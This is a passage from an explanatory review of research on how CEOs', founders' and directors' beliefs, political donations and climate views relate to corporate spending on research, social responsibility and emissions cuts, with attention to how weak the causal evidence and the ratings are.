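It is also unclear whether greater discretion explains the rest. The private companies had less cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term debts, and they borrowed more heavily, both of which should have limited their CEOs' discretion. They also scored lower on an index of risk-taking built from capital spending, intangible assets and long-term debt. Quigley and colleagues suggest that private companies' CEOs exert influence in subtler ways, but acknowledge that these CEOs may simply vary more in ability.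 They do not claim that private ownership causes a larger CEO effect.

The Swedish result is indirect evidence about spending on precaution. It shows that profits differ more from one CEO to the next in large private companies, as one would expect if those CEOs had more freedom, but not that their budgets differ more.

### When the CEO is also the owner

Quigley and colleagues did not separate hired CEOs from CEOs who own the company, although the argument about powerful owners applies only to hired CEOs. Suppose a family owns the chemical company with the ageing pressure vessels. A hired CEO who wants to spend the $50 million on replacing them has to persuade the family. If the CEO is the family member who holds most of the votes, nobody inside the company can refuse. The board can object, but a controlling owner can usually replace it. Lenders, regulators, customers and employees with other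 job offers still limit what the CEO can do.

The Swedish study is probably least informative about these owners. Quigley and colleagues had to drop companies that kept one CEO for all 17 years, because the data can't separate such a CEO's influence from the company's own character. The sample therefore excludes any owner who ran the company throughout.

If a strong owner sets a company's maintenance budget and hires a succession of CEOs to carry it out, spending will hardly change from one CEO to the next. The CEO effect will be near zero, even though one person's beliefs determine the budget. A researcher would have to study the owner. Board chairs also deserve attention, because *The board chair effect across countries* cites evidence that they, too, have a significant effect on performance.

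A CEO with the power to decide what a company does may still keep everything as it was. As Hambrick and Finkelstein wrote in a passage quoted by Quigley and colleagues, "Discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it". The CEO effect doesn't show the direction of change either, because it is a share of variance, and a CEO who doubles the maintenance budget adds to it in the same way as one who slashes it.

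Founders who control their companies differ in how much they spend on research. Bozec and Di Vito (2018) studied 303 listed Canadian companies between 2002 and 2008, including many whose founder was the controlling shareholder. They distinguished ability, the power to direct the company's money, from willingness, an incentive or inclination to spend it on research. All the controlling founders had the ability. Companies whose controlling founders ran them without relatives, and held votes in proportion to their share of the profits, spent more on research and development than other companies. Those whose founders ran them with relatives tended to spend less.

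Companies run by founders without relatives in the business also invested less in the long term than other companies if the founder had excess voting rights, meaning a larger share of the votes than of the profits. Special classes of shares make this possible. A founder with 60 percent of the votes and a claim to 15 percent of the profits can decide how the company spends a dollar but bears only 15 cents of the loss if it is wasted. Bozec and Di Vito argue that such founders gain more from using the company for private benefit than from patient investment. This is only one explanation of the correlation, because founders choose their share structures, and those who insist on extra votes may differ from other founders in other ways.

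### What founder-CEOs spend money on

Many founders run their companies without holding a controlling stake. They usually know the business in detail and have unusual authority over the staff, many of whom they hired. Bozec and Di Vito describe several earlier studies that found higher research spending under founders and several that found no difference. They attribute part of the disagreement to studies that grouped lone founders with family businesses.

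Newer data show a clear difference between founder-led companies and others, but a doubtful one within the same company. In a master's thesis, *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value*, Pettersson and Zymeri (2026) followed 1,578 listed American companies from 2010 to 2024, of which 180 had a founder as CEO at some point. Founder-led companies spent 4.3 percentage points more of their assets on research each year than others in the same industry, after adjusting for size, debt, profitability and growth. That is a large gap, given the sample average of 11.5 percent. Spending on buildings and equipment differed much less.

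When Pettersson and Zymeri compared each company with itself before and after its founder stepped down, the gap in research spending shrank to 2.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 87 founders left during the period, so the estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 1 point less research spending under the founder to about 7 points more, which includes both zero and the original gap.

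Comparisons between founder-led companies and others are hard to interpret because the companies founders still run are not a random sample. Pettersson and Zymeri cite evidence that founders are more likely to step down after unusually good or unusually bad results. The companies that still have founders in charge may have been inclined to invest in research whoever ran them.

Evidence on social responsibility is more ambiguous, because founder ownership and founder management seem to have opposite effects. In *Corporate Social Responsibility in Large Family and Founder Firms*, Block and Wagner (2010) found that companies had better records where founders owned a larger share, mainly because analysts recorded fewer concerns about the companies' conduct. Companies managed by their founders tended to have worse records. Block and Wagner had reasoned that owners publicly associated with a company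 want to protect its reputation, while founders who manage want growth and avoid spending on social responsibility that might slow it.

These results are fragile. When Block and Wagner used ordinary statistical tests and added controls such as industry, an earlier finding that family companies have fewer concerns was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to explanatory variables that overlap too much to separate, and turned to Bayesian analysis, which does not depend on significance tests, but a different method cannot make up for information missing from the data. A typical founder-CEO also owns a good deal of the company, so the estimates for founder management and founder ownership partly cancel, and whether a founder is in charge is a weak predictor of how responsibly the company will behave.

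### What changes when a founder dies

Founder departures caused by death or serious illness offer a better test of cause, because the company's circumstances didn't prompt them. In *'Til death do us part*, Fitzgerald (2022) collected more than 200 cases in which a listed American company lost its founder-CEO this way. He paired each company with one of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed on as CEO, and compared how the two changed over the following years.

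Fitzgerald's design has an advantage over other studies of exogenous turnover, in which the board can replace a CEO with someone similar. In more than four-fifths of the cases, the CEO was the only surviving founder, so the board could not appoint another founder.

Companies that replaced their founders with new CEOs spent about as much on research as companies that kept their founders, but their in-house innovation fell by about 10 percent. The new CEOs were 50 percent more likely to buy other companies, mostly to acquire technology, and they borrowed about 12 percent more. Company value did not differ significantly, because the gains from acquisitions and other changes offset the loss of innovation.

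So founders affect what companies do, but the size of the research budget did not change. This weakens the case that founders cause the higher research spending found in comparisons between companies. It also suggests that the companies lost a founder's technical judgement or authority over inventors more than a belief that research is worth paying for.

Fee and colleagues, studying all kinds of CEOs, found no abnormal change in investment or borrowing after exogenous departures. Founders run only a little over a tenth of listed American companies, so an average across all CEOs could hide a real founder effect. Fitzgerald's results fit the idea that founders have more discretion than hired CEOs, but they could also arise because founders tend to differ more from their successors than hired CEOs do from theirs. The board still chose each successor, so it could have picked someone inclined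 to make acquisitions.

### How a founder's choices can outlast the founder

The research budgets may also not have changed because the founders had shaped their companies so thoroughly that the spending continued without them. Organisational researchers call this imprinting, an idea that goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In a 2013 review of the research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described imprinting as a process in which an organisation passes through a short period when it is unusually open to influence, takes on features that reflect its surroundings at that time, and keeps those features after the surroundings have changed.

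A company's first years are such a period because it has no routines yet. Suppose the founder of a chemical company insists on spending 6 percent of sales on maintenance when rivals spend 4. The company hires engineers who expect that standard, writes inspection schedules based on it and attracts customers who pay for reliability. Twenty years later, a new CEO who thinks 4 percent is enough would have to overrule the engineers, rewrite the schedules and risk losing the customers.

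The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton ran in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. The researchers asked founders of young technology companies what they had originally thought would tie employees to the company, and how they had thought about selecting employees and controlling their work. The answers fell into a few models. In the "commitment" model, for example, founders relied on emotional attachment, chose people who fitted the culture and let colleagues keep one another in line. In the "bureaucracy" model, they hired for specific skills and relied on formal rules.

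*Building the Iron Cage* (1999) reported that companies whose founders had begun with the bureaucratic model later employed more managers and administrators than otherwise similar companies, especially those that had begun with the commitment model. A founder's early ideas predicted how the company later spent part of its payroll. However, founders described their original ideas some years afterwards, and those surrounded by managers may have remembered wanting them all along. A company could also have stayed the same because its founder was still there enforcing the original plan, rather than because of imprinting.

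Researchers can tell these explanations apart only when a founder leaves or has a change of mind. Fitzgerald's cases cover departures, and the results are mixed. Imprinting would explain the steady research budgets, but competition in the industry could also have set them all along. The fall in in-house innovation shows that at least some of a founder's contribution is lost when the founder leaves.

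The Stanford team's *Labor Pains* (2001) showed that leaders could change a company's original employment model, but that more employees left when they did, particularly the longest-serving ones, and the departures hurt the company's later performance. The people who had joined because of the founder's original beliefs were apparently the least willing to work under new ones. A founder who comes to care more or less about precaution may therefore find that the company follows slowly and loses some of its most experienced staff. However, the Stanford studies concerned employment practices, and a founder can cut a budget line much faster than change a culture.

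Imprinting can also lead studies of the CEO effect to attribute a founder's influence to the company. If the chemical company's next three CEOs all keep maintenance at the founder's 6 percent, the extra 2 points will count as a company effect in a variance study that begins after the founder has left.

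## Donation records: CEO politics and spending on social responsibility

Researchers cannot tell what a CEO wants to spend money on just from knowing that the CEO founded the company or has wide discretion. American studies often use campaign donations as evidence. Recipients must report donations above $200 to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the donor's name and employer. Researchers can therefore estimate the politics of CEOs who would never answer a questionnaire.

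Most of these studies compare CEOs' politics with corporate social responsibility (CSR). American liberals, who mostly support the Democrats, tend to think that companies have duties to workers and the public, while conservatives, who mostly support the Republicans, put shareholders first. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2012), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?*, cite a survey in which 96 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to make sure that companies address social issues. Most Republicans agreed too, so party is an imprecise measure of this attitude. Some researchers use a narrower measure, such as whether directors donate to pro-environment candidates.

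### From donations to a score

*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) introduced an index of political leaning that many later studies copied. It averages four shares, each running from 0 (everything to Republicans) to 1 (everything to Democrats). Suppose a CEO made ten donations in ten years, two of them to Democrats (a share of 0.2). Democrats received $2,000 of the $20,000 donated (0.1) and made up two of the eight recipients (0.25). The CEO gave in five of the years, and to Democrats in one of those five (0.2). The CEO's score is the average, about 0.19.

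| Indicator | Democrats | Both parties | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of donations | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Amount given | $2,000 | $20,000 | 0.10 |
| Years with a donation | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Different recipients | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The four indicators average 0.19, which makes this CEO fairly conservative. Using four prevents one large cheque from deciding the score. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky use only the amount donated, which gives 0.10. *Sustainable by Ideology?* (Heubeck and Ahrens, 2025) uses a scale from −1 to +1, on which the same CEO scores −0.8.

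The choice of formula probably matters little, because most CEOs who donate give almost everything to one party. The choice of years matters more. Chin and colleagues counted only donations from the ten years before the CEO took office, and Di Giuli and Kostovetsky counted everything before the year they were studying. Heubeck and Ahrens counted a CEO's whole history, including donations made after the company's results were known, some of which could be a response to those results.

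### Non-donors and strategic donors

The economist Edoardo Teso found that 40.5 percent of some 400,000 corporate leaders made political donations between 1999 and 2018, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020). But Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, found that giving is nearly universal among the directors and executives of the Fortune 500, the 500 American companies with the highest revenue.

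Di Giuli and Kostovetsky gave non-donors a score of 0.5, which treats CEOs who avoid politics as centrists, but their results held when they excluded non-donors. Heubeck and Ahrens excluded non-donors unless they had a publicly known affiliation, and had donation records for 216 of their original 419 CEOs. Axios' *Corporate America's leftward shift* (2024) notes that executives who donate may be more polarised than those who don't. If so, studies of donors will exaggerate how much politics matters for a typical CEO.

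Donations can also serve a company's business interests. Teso found that corporate leaders were 11 percent more likely to give to a member of Congress once that member joined a committee that mattered to their company. *Mixing Motives*, which uses donation records from 1980 to 2024, concludes that executives give partly out of conviction and partly for access. It treats giving to both parties' candidates for the same chamber of Congress as one sign of strategic giving. According to its supplementary appendix, 38.6 percent of large-company CEOs who donated in an election cycle gave at least some money strategically. Under stricter definitions, the figure was 31 to 33 percent, compared with about 3 percent of ordinary donors.

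The appendix also compares executives with ordinary donors whose giving was nearly the same before the executives were promoted. Becoming CEO of a large company raised the strategic share of a person's donations by about 20 percentage points. This supports Chin and colleagues' decision to stop counting donations when the CEO took office. That decision only partly solves the problem, because most future CEOs are already senior executives, and becoming an executive at a large company raised the strategic share by about 11 points.

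If strategic giving only adds noise to the measure of a CEO's politics, it will make the link between politics and spending look weaker than it is. For example, a conservative CEO who starts donating to the Democratic chair of a chemicals committee will move towards the middle of the scale without a change of mind. But strategic giving can also create a false link. The head of a solar company may support Democrats because they subsidise solar power, and the company will have a good environmental record whatever its head believes.

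Di Giuli and Kostovetsky tested for this using share prices after the elections of 2000, 2002 and 2004, in which Republicans did better than expected. Companies whose shares rose most presumably had the most to gain from Republican rule, but their leaders were no more likely to be Republican donors. Controlling for the share price reaction also did not change the link between politics and CSR. So executives do not seem to choose their main party based on which is better for the company, even if they make some donations for access.

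### Convictions in good years and bad

Chin and colleagues applied their index to 249 CEOs and found that CSR improved more under liberal CEOs than under conservative ones. As upper echelons theory predicts, the difference was larger when the CEO had more power, and slight when the CEO was weak relative to the board.

The researchers also found that conservative CEOs supported CSR when the company was doing well and cut back when it was not, while liberal CEOs' support depended much less on performance. *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), an extract on Social Science Space, calls conservative CEOs "fair weather supporters". These CEOs seem to regard CSR as optional, to be done when the company can spare the money.

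This is more useful for prediction than an average difference. Two chemical companies might spend the same on community projects in a profitable year, one because its CEO thinks the company has a duty to and the other because it can afford to. The CEOs' different values would show in their spending only after profits fell. Studies that cover only prosperous years may therefore underestimate how much values matter.

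Giving a CEO more power does not by itself lead to more spending on social responsibility. *How do powerful CEOs view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?* (2013) measured power by the CEO's share of the top executives' pay. CSR rose with the CEO's power up to a point, but the most powerful CEOs cut it. The paper attributes this to entrenchment, meaning these CEOs no longer need to keep other groups happy. Another possibility is that power lets CEOs follow their convictions, and more of them are conservative than liberal. In Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's data, CEOs gave an average of 59 percent of their donations to Republicans.

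### What the difference costs

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2014) tried to express the difference in dollars. They studied the 3,000 largest listed American companies from 2003 to 2009, using KLD's CSR ratings. Among companies of similar size and finances in the same industry and state, those whose CEO gave only to Democrats scored 0.154 standard deviations higher than those whose CEO gave only to Republicans.

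The independent directors' politics appeared to matter at least as much. A company where three-quarters of these directors were Democrats scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than one where a quarter were. This fits Chin and colleagues' finding that a strong board can override the CEO's politics.

To express the ratings in dollars, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky compared them with companies' overheads, which include charitable giving, childcare and safety programmes. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.4 percent higher overheads, or $44 million a year at the average company. They then combined the politics of the CEO, directors, founders and home state in a single index. Companies that were strongly Democratic on this index spent about $18 million a year more than strongly Republican ones, or nearly 10 percent of the average company's net income.

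The CEO's part of this is much smaller. The difference between a CEO who donates only to Democrats and one who donates only to Republicans is about $7 million a year (0.154 times $44 million), or 1 percent of average overheads. For the very large companies in the S&P 500 stock index, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky put the difference due to all the political influences together at $80 million. That number is doubtful because it applies the average effect for all companies to the S&P 500, and they found no significant effect of politics in the largest fifth of companies. The effect was strongest in medium-sized companies. They suggest that good works clearly pay for themselves at big, visible companies and clearly don't at small ones, so leaders' preferences make a difference only at companies in between.

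The conversion also leaves out capital spending. The cost of replacing a chemical company's ageing pressure vessels, for example, would not appear in overheads. The link with the CEO's politics was significant for the environment and for diversity, but not for employee relations, which includes health and safety programmes and is the category closest to spending on precaution. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky suggest that politics in general might be only weakly related to this category because it gives credit for a unionised workforce, and managers who deal with unions may donate to Republicans to weaken the unions.

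It is uncertain whether the CEO's politics cause any of the difference. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky wanted a source of variation unrelated to the company's later conduct, so they used the politics of the state where its founder went to college. With this method, the company's overall political environment still predicted its rating, but the CEO's politics were not a significant predictor. The CEO's politics were also not significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. Ratings change slowly and the researchers had only seven years of data, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

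They found little sign that responsible companies attract Democratic CEOs. When a company hired a CEO from outside, its previous social responsibility rating did not predict the new CEO's donations. This is some evidence against one kind of selection, but past ratings would not show what a board was planning when it chose the CEO.

### The employees' politics

A CEO's politics may also matter less than they seem to because they resemble those of the workforce. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017) averaged the donations of everyone they could match to a Fortune 500 company and called the result the company's organisational political ideology. They used 1.4 million donations, according to Penn State's *Research reveals that a donor's company is best predictor of political leanings*. Hambrick also worked on the 2013 study of CEOs, so the 2017 paper partly challenged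 his own earlier explanation.

Between 1998 and 2012, companies with liberal employees did better on all three of the study's measures: KLD ratings, the percentage of women in top management, and health cover for same-sex partners. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Gupta and colleagues say the effect exists "above and beyond" the CEO's ideology. They found that employees' politics had more influence than the CEO's or the top team's, and that the CEO's politics did not predict corporate social responsibility.

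Gupta and colleagues argue that people at every level make decisions that involve values, and that a CEO cannot simply order them to think differently. The effect of employees' politics was stronger in industries that depend on skilled staff, where managers tend to delegate more, and at companies where the CEO had been with the company for a long time. They suggest that such CEOs understand the company's outlook better, while newcomers may want to make changes. *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* examined 558 protests against Fortune 500 companies and found that companies with liberal workforces conceded more to activists, especially when more of their employees were close to headquarters.

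However, the comparison between employees and CEOs is not quite fair, because an average over thousands of donors measures politics much more precisely than the record of one CEO, who may have made five donations, two of them to gain access to politicians. When a statistical model includes two related measures, the estimated effect of the more precise one tends to include some of the other's effect. The result shows that employees' politics are a serious rival explanation, but showing that CEOs hardly matter would require an equally precise measure of CEOs' politics.

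The direction of influence is also hard to establish. Liberal employees may choose a company because of what its CEO has made of it, and executives may adopt the politics of those around them. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, followed 823 American companies over 21 years and found evidence that colleagues' influence changes top teams' politics, independently of the CEO's position. A donation score is therefore less fixed than Chin and colleagues' theory assumes, and it may partly reflect the company's influence on the executive.

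### Results that depend on the setting

Petrenko and colleagues, in a 2016 study, also found that CEOs' politics did not predict improvements in corporate social responsibility (CSR). They measured CEOs' narcissism by having people rate videos of them, and concluded that narcissistic CEOs invest in CSR to win attention for themselves. If they are right, a narcissistic conservative may spend as much on CSR as a liberal who believes in it.

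The link may also depend on the president's party. Jeong and Kim (2019) studied 751 American CEOs in *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* and found that companies with liberal CEOs did more good and less harm. But under a Democratic president, having a liberal CEO made less difference to how much good a company did. Perhaps conservative CEOs expect new regulation at such times and act before it arrives, or perhaps liberal CEOs feel the government is taking care of the problem.

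Campayo-Sanchez, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *If the wind blows, adjust your sail* that CEOs feel threatened when the opposing party governs, so they hold on to cash and spend less on CSR. If so, liberal CEOs' lead in CSR should shrink under a Republican president, whereas Jeong and Kim's results imply that it grows. Campayo-Sanchez and colleagues also found that American hotel companies gained less market value from announcing CSR activities when the CEO's politics clashed with the government's. That finding is about investors' reactions, not how much the hotels spent.

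Heubeck and Ahrens provide some of the newest evidence, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. These resemble CSR ratings but also cover how a company is run, such as whether its board is independent. In a sample of 233 American manufacturers between 2016 and 2019, moving from the most conservative to the most liberal CEO raised the score by about 3.4 points out of 100. A CEO's degree from one of the eight elite American universities in the Ivy League lowered it by 4.9 points, which Heubeck and Ahrens had not predicted.

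The result on politics is based on few cases. Heubeck and Ahrens compared each company with itself over time but gave each CEO a single, fixed political score, so they could estimate the effect of politics only from companies that changed CEO during those four years. They also found no significant effect of politics on the environmental part of companies' social responsibility scores, whereas Di Giuli and Kostovetsky had found a link there. The studies differ in period, industry and rating agency, and the difference in rating agency may matter more than one would expect.

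### What a CSR rating measures

KLD's analysts answered yes or no to dozens of questions about each company. A yes counted as either a strength, such as having strong health and safety programmes, or a concern, such as having paid fines for breaking environmental rules. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky used 30 strengths and 26 concerns. They left out questions about the diversity of the CEO and board, because women and members of minorities are more likely to be Democrats and their presence alone would have raised a company's score.

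Subtracting concerns from strengths gives every item the same weight. A company gets one point for good childcare and one for good safety programmes, regardless of how much each costs or how many people it helps. Other agencies use more elaborate scales, but they must still choose which topics to include, how to measure each one and how much weight to give it.

Agencies that rate companies' social responsibility often disagree. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) cites research by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, who found that the correlations between pairs of major agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measuring the same topic in different ways accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement. For instance, one agency might judge safety at a chemical company by its injury rate, and another by whether it has a written policy. *ESG Integration into Corporate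 Strategy Value Realization* (2025) cites an average correlation of about 0.45 among seven agencies that rated S&P 500 companies. By comparison, different agencies' ratings of companies' ability to repay debt have correlations near 0.99.

Disagreement between rating agencies can change a study's conclusion. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) looked for greenwashing among 200 large European companies by comparing each one's environmental rating with its actual emissions. With one agency's ratings, companies in the leading stock market indexes seemed to greenwash more than others. That difference disappeared with another agency's ratings, although companies that used more renewable energy still greenwashed less.

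Even a single agency's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the company. According to *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026), agencies sometimes update or reweight their scores in ways that alter ratings they have already published. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) cites evidence that ESG funds buy more shares in companies after purely mechanical upgrades, which reflect no change at the companies themselves.

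Random errors of this kind make it harder to detect an effect of CEOs' politics, so the true effect could be larger than the estimates. But not all the errors are random. If liberal CEOs are keener to publish policies and reports, and an agency rewards companies for publishing them, liberal CEOs will appear to do more even if they spend the same. Wernicke and colleagues' estimate of a 30 percent CEO effect on CSR has the same weakness.

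Ratings are an especially poor measure of spending on accident prevention. A chemical company that already has credit for its safety programmes may spend $50 million on new pressure vessels without raising its rating, while another may earn the same credit with a cheap but well-documented programme. On a percentile scale such as the one Heubeck and Ahrens used, a company can also fall because others have improved. Many of KLD's concerns record things that have already gone wrong, so a company that neglects its vessels may keep a clean record for years until one ruptures.

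## Executives' climate beliefs and environmental investment

Research on climate change can be more specific than research on CEOs' politics and social responsibility ratings, because politics combine many beliefs and values and the ratings combine many kinds of conduct. A company's emissions add to one large, long-run risk that falls mostly on other people, so this research comes closer than most to testing whether leaders who believe in such a risk will pay to reduce it.

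Different beliefs could lead a company to cut its emissions. Suppose a chemical company heats its reactors with old coal-fired boilers that would cost $50 million to replace. One CEO might approve the spending because they believe warming will do great harm. Another might doubt that but still approve it because they expect a carbon tax or cheap clean energy. The company could also spend much less and just publish its emissions or promise to cut them by 2050. Studies of climate beliefs differ in which belief they measure and which of these actions they count.

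### Directors who fund green candidates

In the largest study of directors' environmental views, researchers matched about 88,500 directors of listed American companies to records of political donations from 1990 to 2023. A candidate counted as "green" if at least half of what environmental groups spent for or against that candidate was in support. A director counted as "light green" if at least half of their donations in an election cycle went to green candidates, and "dark green" if all of them did. This measure is narrower than support for Democrats, because most Democratic candidates received nothing from environmental groups.

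Only 39 percent of the directors had donated at all. The researchers counted the rest as not green, so they must have missed some environmentalists. Even so, the average company had 1.77 light green directors after 2005. Mining, oil and gas companies had the fewest and utilities the most.

The researchers then compared companies with few dark green directors (the 10th percentile) to those with many (the 90th percentile). They used donations from the previous election cycle and controlled for lasting differences between companies, yearly trends in each industry and the other directors' politics.

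| Company action | Chance with few green directors | Chance with many green directors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its emissions to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data | 7.3% | 8.4% | 1.2 points |
| Appoints an executive-level sustainability chief | 8.1% | 9.3% | 1.1 points |
| Joins a coalition in favour of climate action | 2.1% | 2.8% | 0.7 points |

These differences are small in absolute terms, but because few companies do any of these things, they amount to a one-third increase in the chance of joining a coalition and an increase of about 15 percent in the chance of doing each of the other two. The raw differences are much larger. About 3 percent of companies without a light green director reported to CDP, compared with 26 percent of those with five or more. Most of that gap probably reflects other differences between the companies, such as large companies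 having bigger boards and more reasons to report.

Green directors also did not make a company significantly less likely to join a coalition against climate action. Among the 535 largest companies, those with many dark green directors were 13.5 percentage points more likely to have promised net-zero emissions, but no more likely to have a defined target for reducing emissions. The net-zero result comes from a single point in time and was not significant for light green directors.

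The researchers describe all these results as associations. When they replaced the number of green directors with the amount donated to green candidates, the associations were in the same direction but no longer significant. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could undo the result on CDP reporting if it explained a little over 0.3 percent of the remaining variation in both reporting and green directors. They considered such a factor unlikely because it would have to be more than four times as strong as the number of employees. That comparison is not very reassuring, since the model had already removed lasting differences in company size, leaving less variation for the number of employees to explain.

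The link was about the same whether or not the CEO or chair was green, which suggests that other directors' views matter too. But the study's outcomes are all disclosures, appointments, memberships or promises, which a board could approve without replacing any of the company's coal-fired boilers.

### Local opinion in place of executives' opinions

Several studies measure outcomes closer to companies' actual emissions, but they measure belief much less directly. They use public opinion in the county around a company or its facilities because, unlike surveys of executives, surveys of the public cover the whole country.

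Dowell, Lyon and Pickens, in *Grand Challenges and Local Beliefs*, studied greenhouse gas emissions from 809 American industrial facilities between 2010 and 2015. They used a 2010 survey of more than 50,000 people to calculate the share of each county's respondents who were concerned about climate change. They tested whether emissions fell faster in counties where that share was higher, allowing for changes in each facility's output.

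By 2015, a facility in a county where 33 percent of people were concerned about climate change emitted about 19 percent more than a similar one where 69 percent were. Opinion around the company's headquarters mattered too, with a difference of about 12 percent. Local concern seemed to reduce a facility's emissions mainly when people near headquarters were also concerned, although the evidence for this was weak. One would expect this pattern if local managers need head office to pay for new equipment.

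These would be large effects, but the statistical support is weak. If local opinion had no influence, chance would still produce links this strong about one time in twenty. The 809 facilities are also only about a tenth of those in the government's emissions data. Dowell and colleagues left out counties with fewer than 25 survey respondents and facilities without output data. When they included every facility with any local respondents, the link disappeared. They attribute this to unreliable estimates of opinion in counties with few respondents. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown whether the result holds for most facilities.

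Greenhouse gases do no extra harm near their source, so residents gain little from cuts at their local plant. Dowell and colleagues therefore think the most likely explanation for their results is that managers and employees share their neighbours' concern. Local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, did not explain the results. The researchers also mention that companies in concerned areas may expect regulation sooner, or find that lower emissions help with morale and pay demands, and that managers may themselves shape local opinion.

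Afzali, Colak and Vähämaa (2024), in *Climate Change Denial and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, measured local denial of climate change rather than concern about it. Where denial was one standard deviation higher, companies' environmental ratings were 4.9 percent lower, a difference of only about a tenth of the typical spread in ratings between companies. Adding local denial to a model that included other characteristics of the company and county raised the share of variance explained from 30.9 to 31.1 percent.

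Companies in high-denial counties also broke federal environmental rules more often, which is better evidence of conduct than a rating. When a company moved its headquarters to a county with more denial, its rating fell. The new location may not have caused the fall, because executives decide where to move. A CEO who cares little about emissions may be more willing to choose such a county, and would probably have let the rating slip anyway.

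*How Climate Risk Beliefs Shape Corporate Social Responsibility?* explicitly uses county opinion as a proxy for managers' beliefs. It reports higher ESG scores in counties where more residents believe climate change is happening, but the link was significant only for companies with institutional investors, such as investment funds, based nearby. Managers of companies without local investors live in the same counties, so if managers' own beliefs were the main cause, some link should have appeared at those companies too.

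County opinion is a poor guide to one CEO's opinion. Two CEOs in the same county get the same score, even if one thinks climate change is an emergency and the other thinks it is a hoax. CEOs are also much richer than most residents, and many moved to the area for the job. County opinion also includes the views of employees, lenders and local officials, who may influence the company directly. These studies therefore cannot estimate how a company's environmental investment would change if it replaced a sceptical CEO with one worried about climate change.

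### What CEOs write about

A CEO's annual letter to shareholders is presented as the CEO's own words, though someone else may have written it. In *Does the CEO's Attention Affect How Well the Firm Performs Environmentally?*, Alshorman, Abweny and Ahmed (2026) used four lists of environmental words to measure how much CEOs wrote about the environment. They studied 75 non-financial companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, between 2011 and 2019. Companies whose CEOs wrote more about the environment had better environmental performance, both in the same year and later. The link was strongest for emissions reduction, a category that reflects companies' commitments as well as their results.

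Alshorman and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may write the letters, but cite evidence that the CEO usually approves the final draft, and that letters stay similar under one CEO and change a good deal under the next. The letters are therefore a reasonable record of what the CEO is willing to sign, but a weaker record of what the CEO believes, because a CEO who privately doubts climate science may still write about it to please investors.

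Better environmental performance could also lead companies to write more about the environment. A company that has just replaced its boilers may mention this in its letter, and its emissions will stay low the following year, so finding better performance after the letter does not show which caused the other. Boards may also pick a CEO to improve environmental performance. Alshorman and colleagues cite research by Aragón-Correa and colleagues, who found that companies tend to replace their CEO after a large environmental fine, and that environmental awareness and performance then both improve.

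In a study of 956 Chinese companies that Alshorman and colleagues describe, Huang and colleagues found that managers' attention to specific environmental problems did more for green innovation than attention to broad ones. Investors may likewise learn more about next year's budget from what executives write about a specific problem, such as the company's boilers, than from a general letter about the planet.

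CEOs' letters can also reveal a general caution unrelated to climate. Wagner and Fischer-Kreer compared CEOs at 512 large American companies by whether their letters focused on pursuing gains or avoiding losses. Emissions were higher under CEOs who focused on pursuing gains and lower under those who focused on avoiding losses. If caution alone lowers emissions, a cautious CEO could appear to act on a belief about climate change without holding one.

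### Stated concern and money

Asking executives directly avoids having to infer their beliefs from donations, neighbours or vocabulary, but their answers can change quickly. In 2021, a third of the CEOs surveyed by the accounting firm PwC said they were very or extremely concerned about climate change. A year later, the figure was 14 percent on a similar question, according to PwC's *Climate leadership wanted*. CEOs are unlikely to have changed their minds about climate science that fast. The 2021 question asked about threats to the company over the next 12 months, and by 2022 inflation may have seemed more urgent. The question was therefore a poor measure of what CEOs believed about a risk that will last for decades.

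*From trade-offs to payoffs* (De Lange and Jackson-Moore, 2024) reports that 30 percent of the 4,702 CEOs in PwC's later survey expected climate change to drive shifts in their business model within three years. Quartz reported that fewer than half had included climate risk in their financial planning and nearly a third had no plans to. Leaving it out is not always a failure to act on belief, since some CEOs may expect climate change to have no effect on their company.

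Other surveys suggest that concerned executives often lack support or money. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 38 percent of executives said a lack of buy-in or accountability from the CEO or other senior leaders was holding back their company's climate action. Two-thirds expected their company to cut its environmental efforts in a downturn, much like the conservative CEOs who supported social responsibility only in good years. In a survey of senior executives described by Trellis, a sustainability news site, a quarter said they had felt little or no pressure from their board or management to change anything. These executives have an interest in blaming someone else, but their answers fit the idea that executives' beliefs affect spending only when they have enough managerial discretion.

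Businesses often state ambitious plans for green investment. In a poll by the consultancy Capgemini, reported in Holder's *Global survey*, eight in ten large businesses said they planned to increase it. *Firm climate investment* (Srivastava, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) used a 2023 survey in which finance chiefs at 2,108 British companies said how climate change had affected their capital spending. It estimated that climate-related investment had made up about 2.5 percent of capital spending over the previous three years, or £6 billion a year. The finance chiefs expected it to rise to 5.5 percent over the next three, or £13 billion a year. Britain's path to net-zero emissions would require businesses to invest about £20 billion to £22 billion a year.

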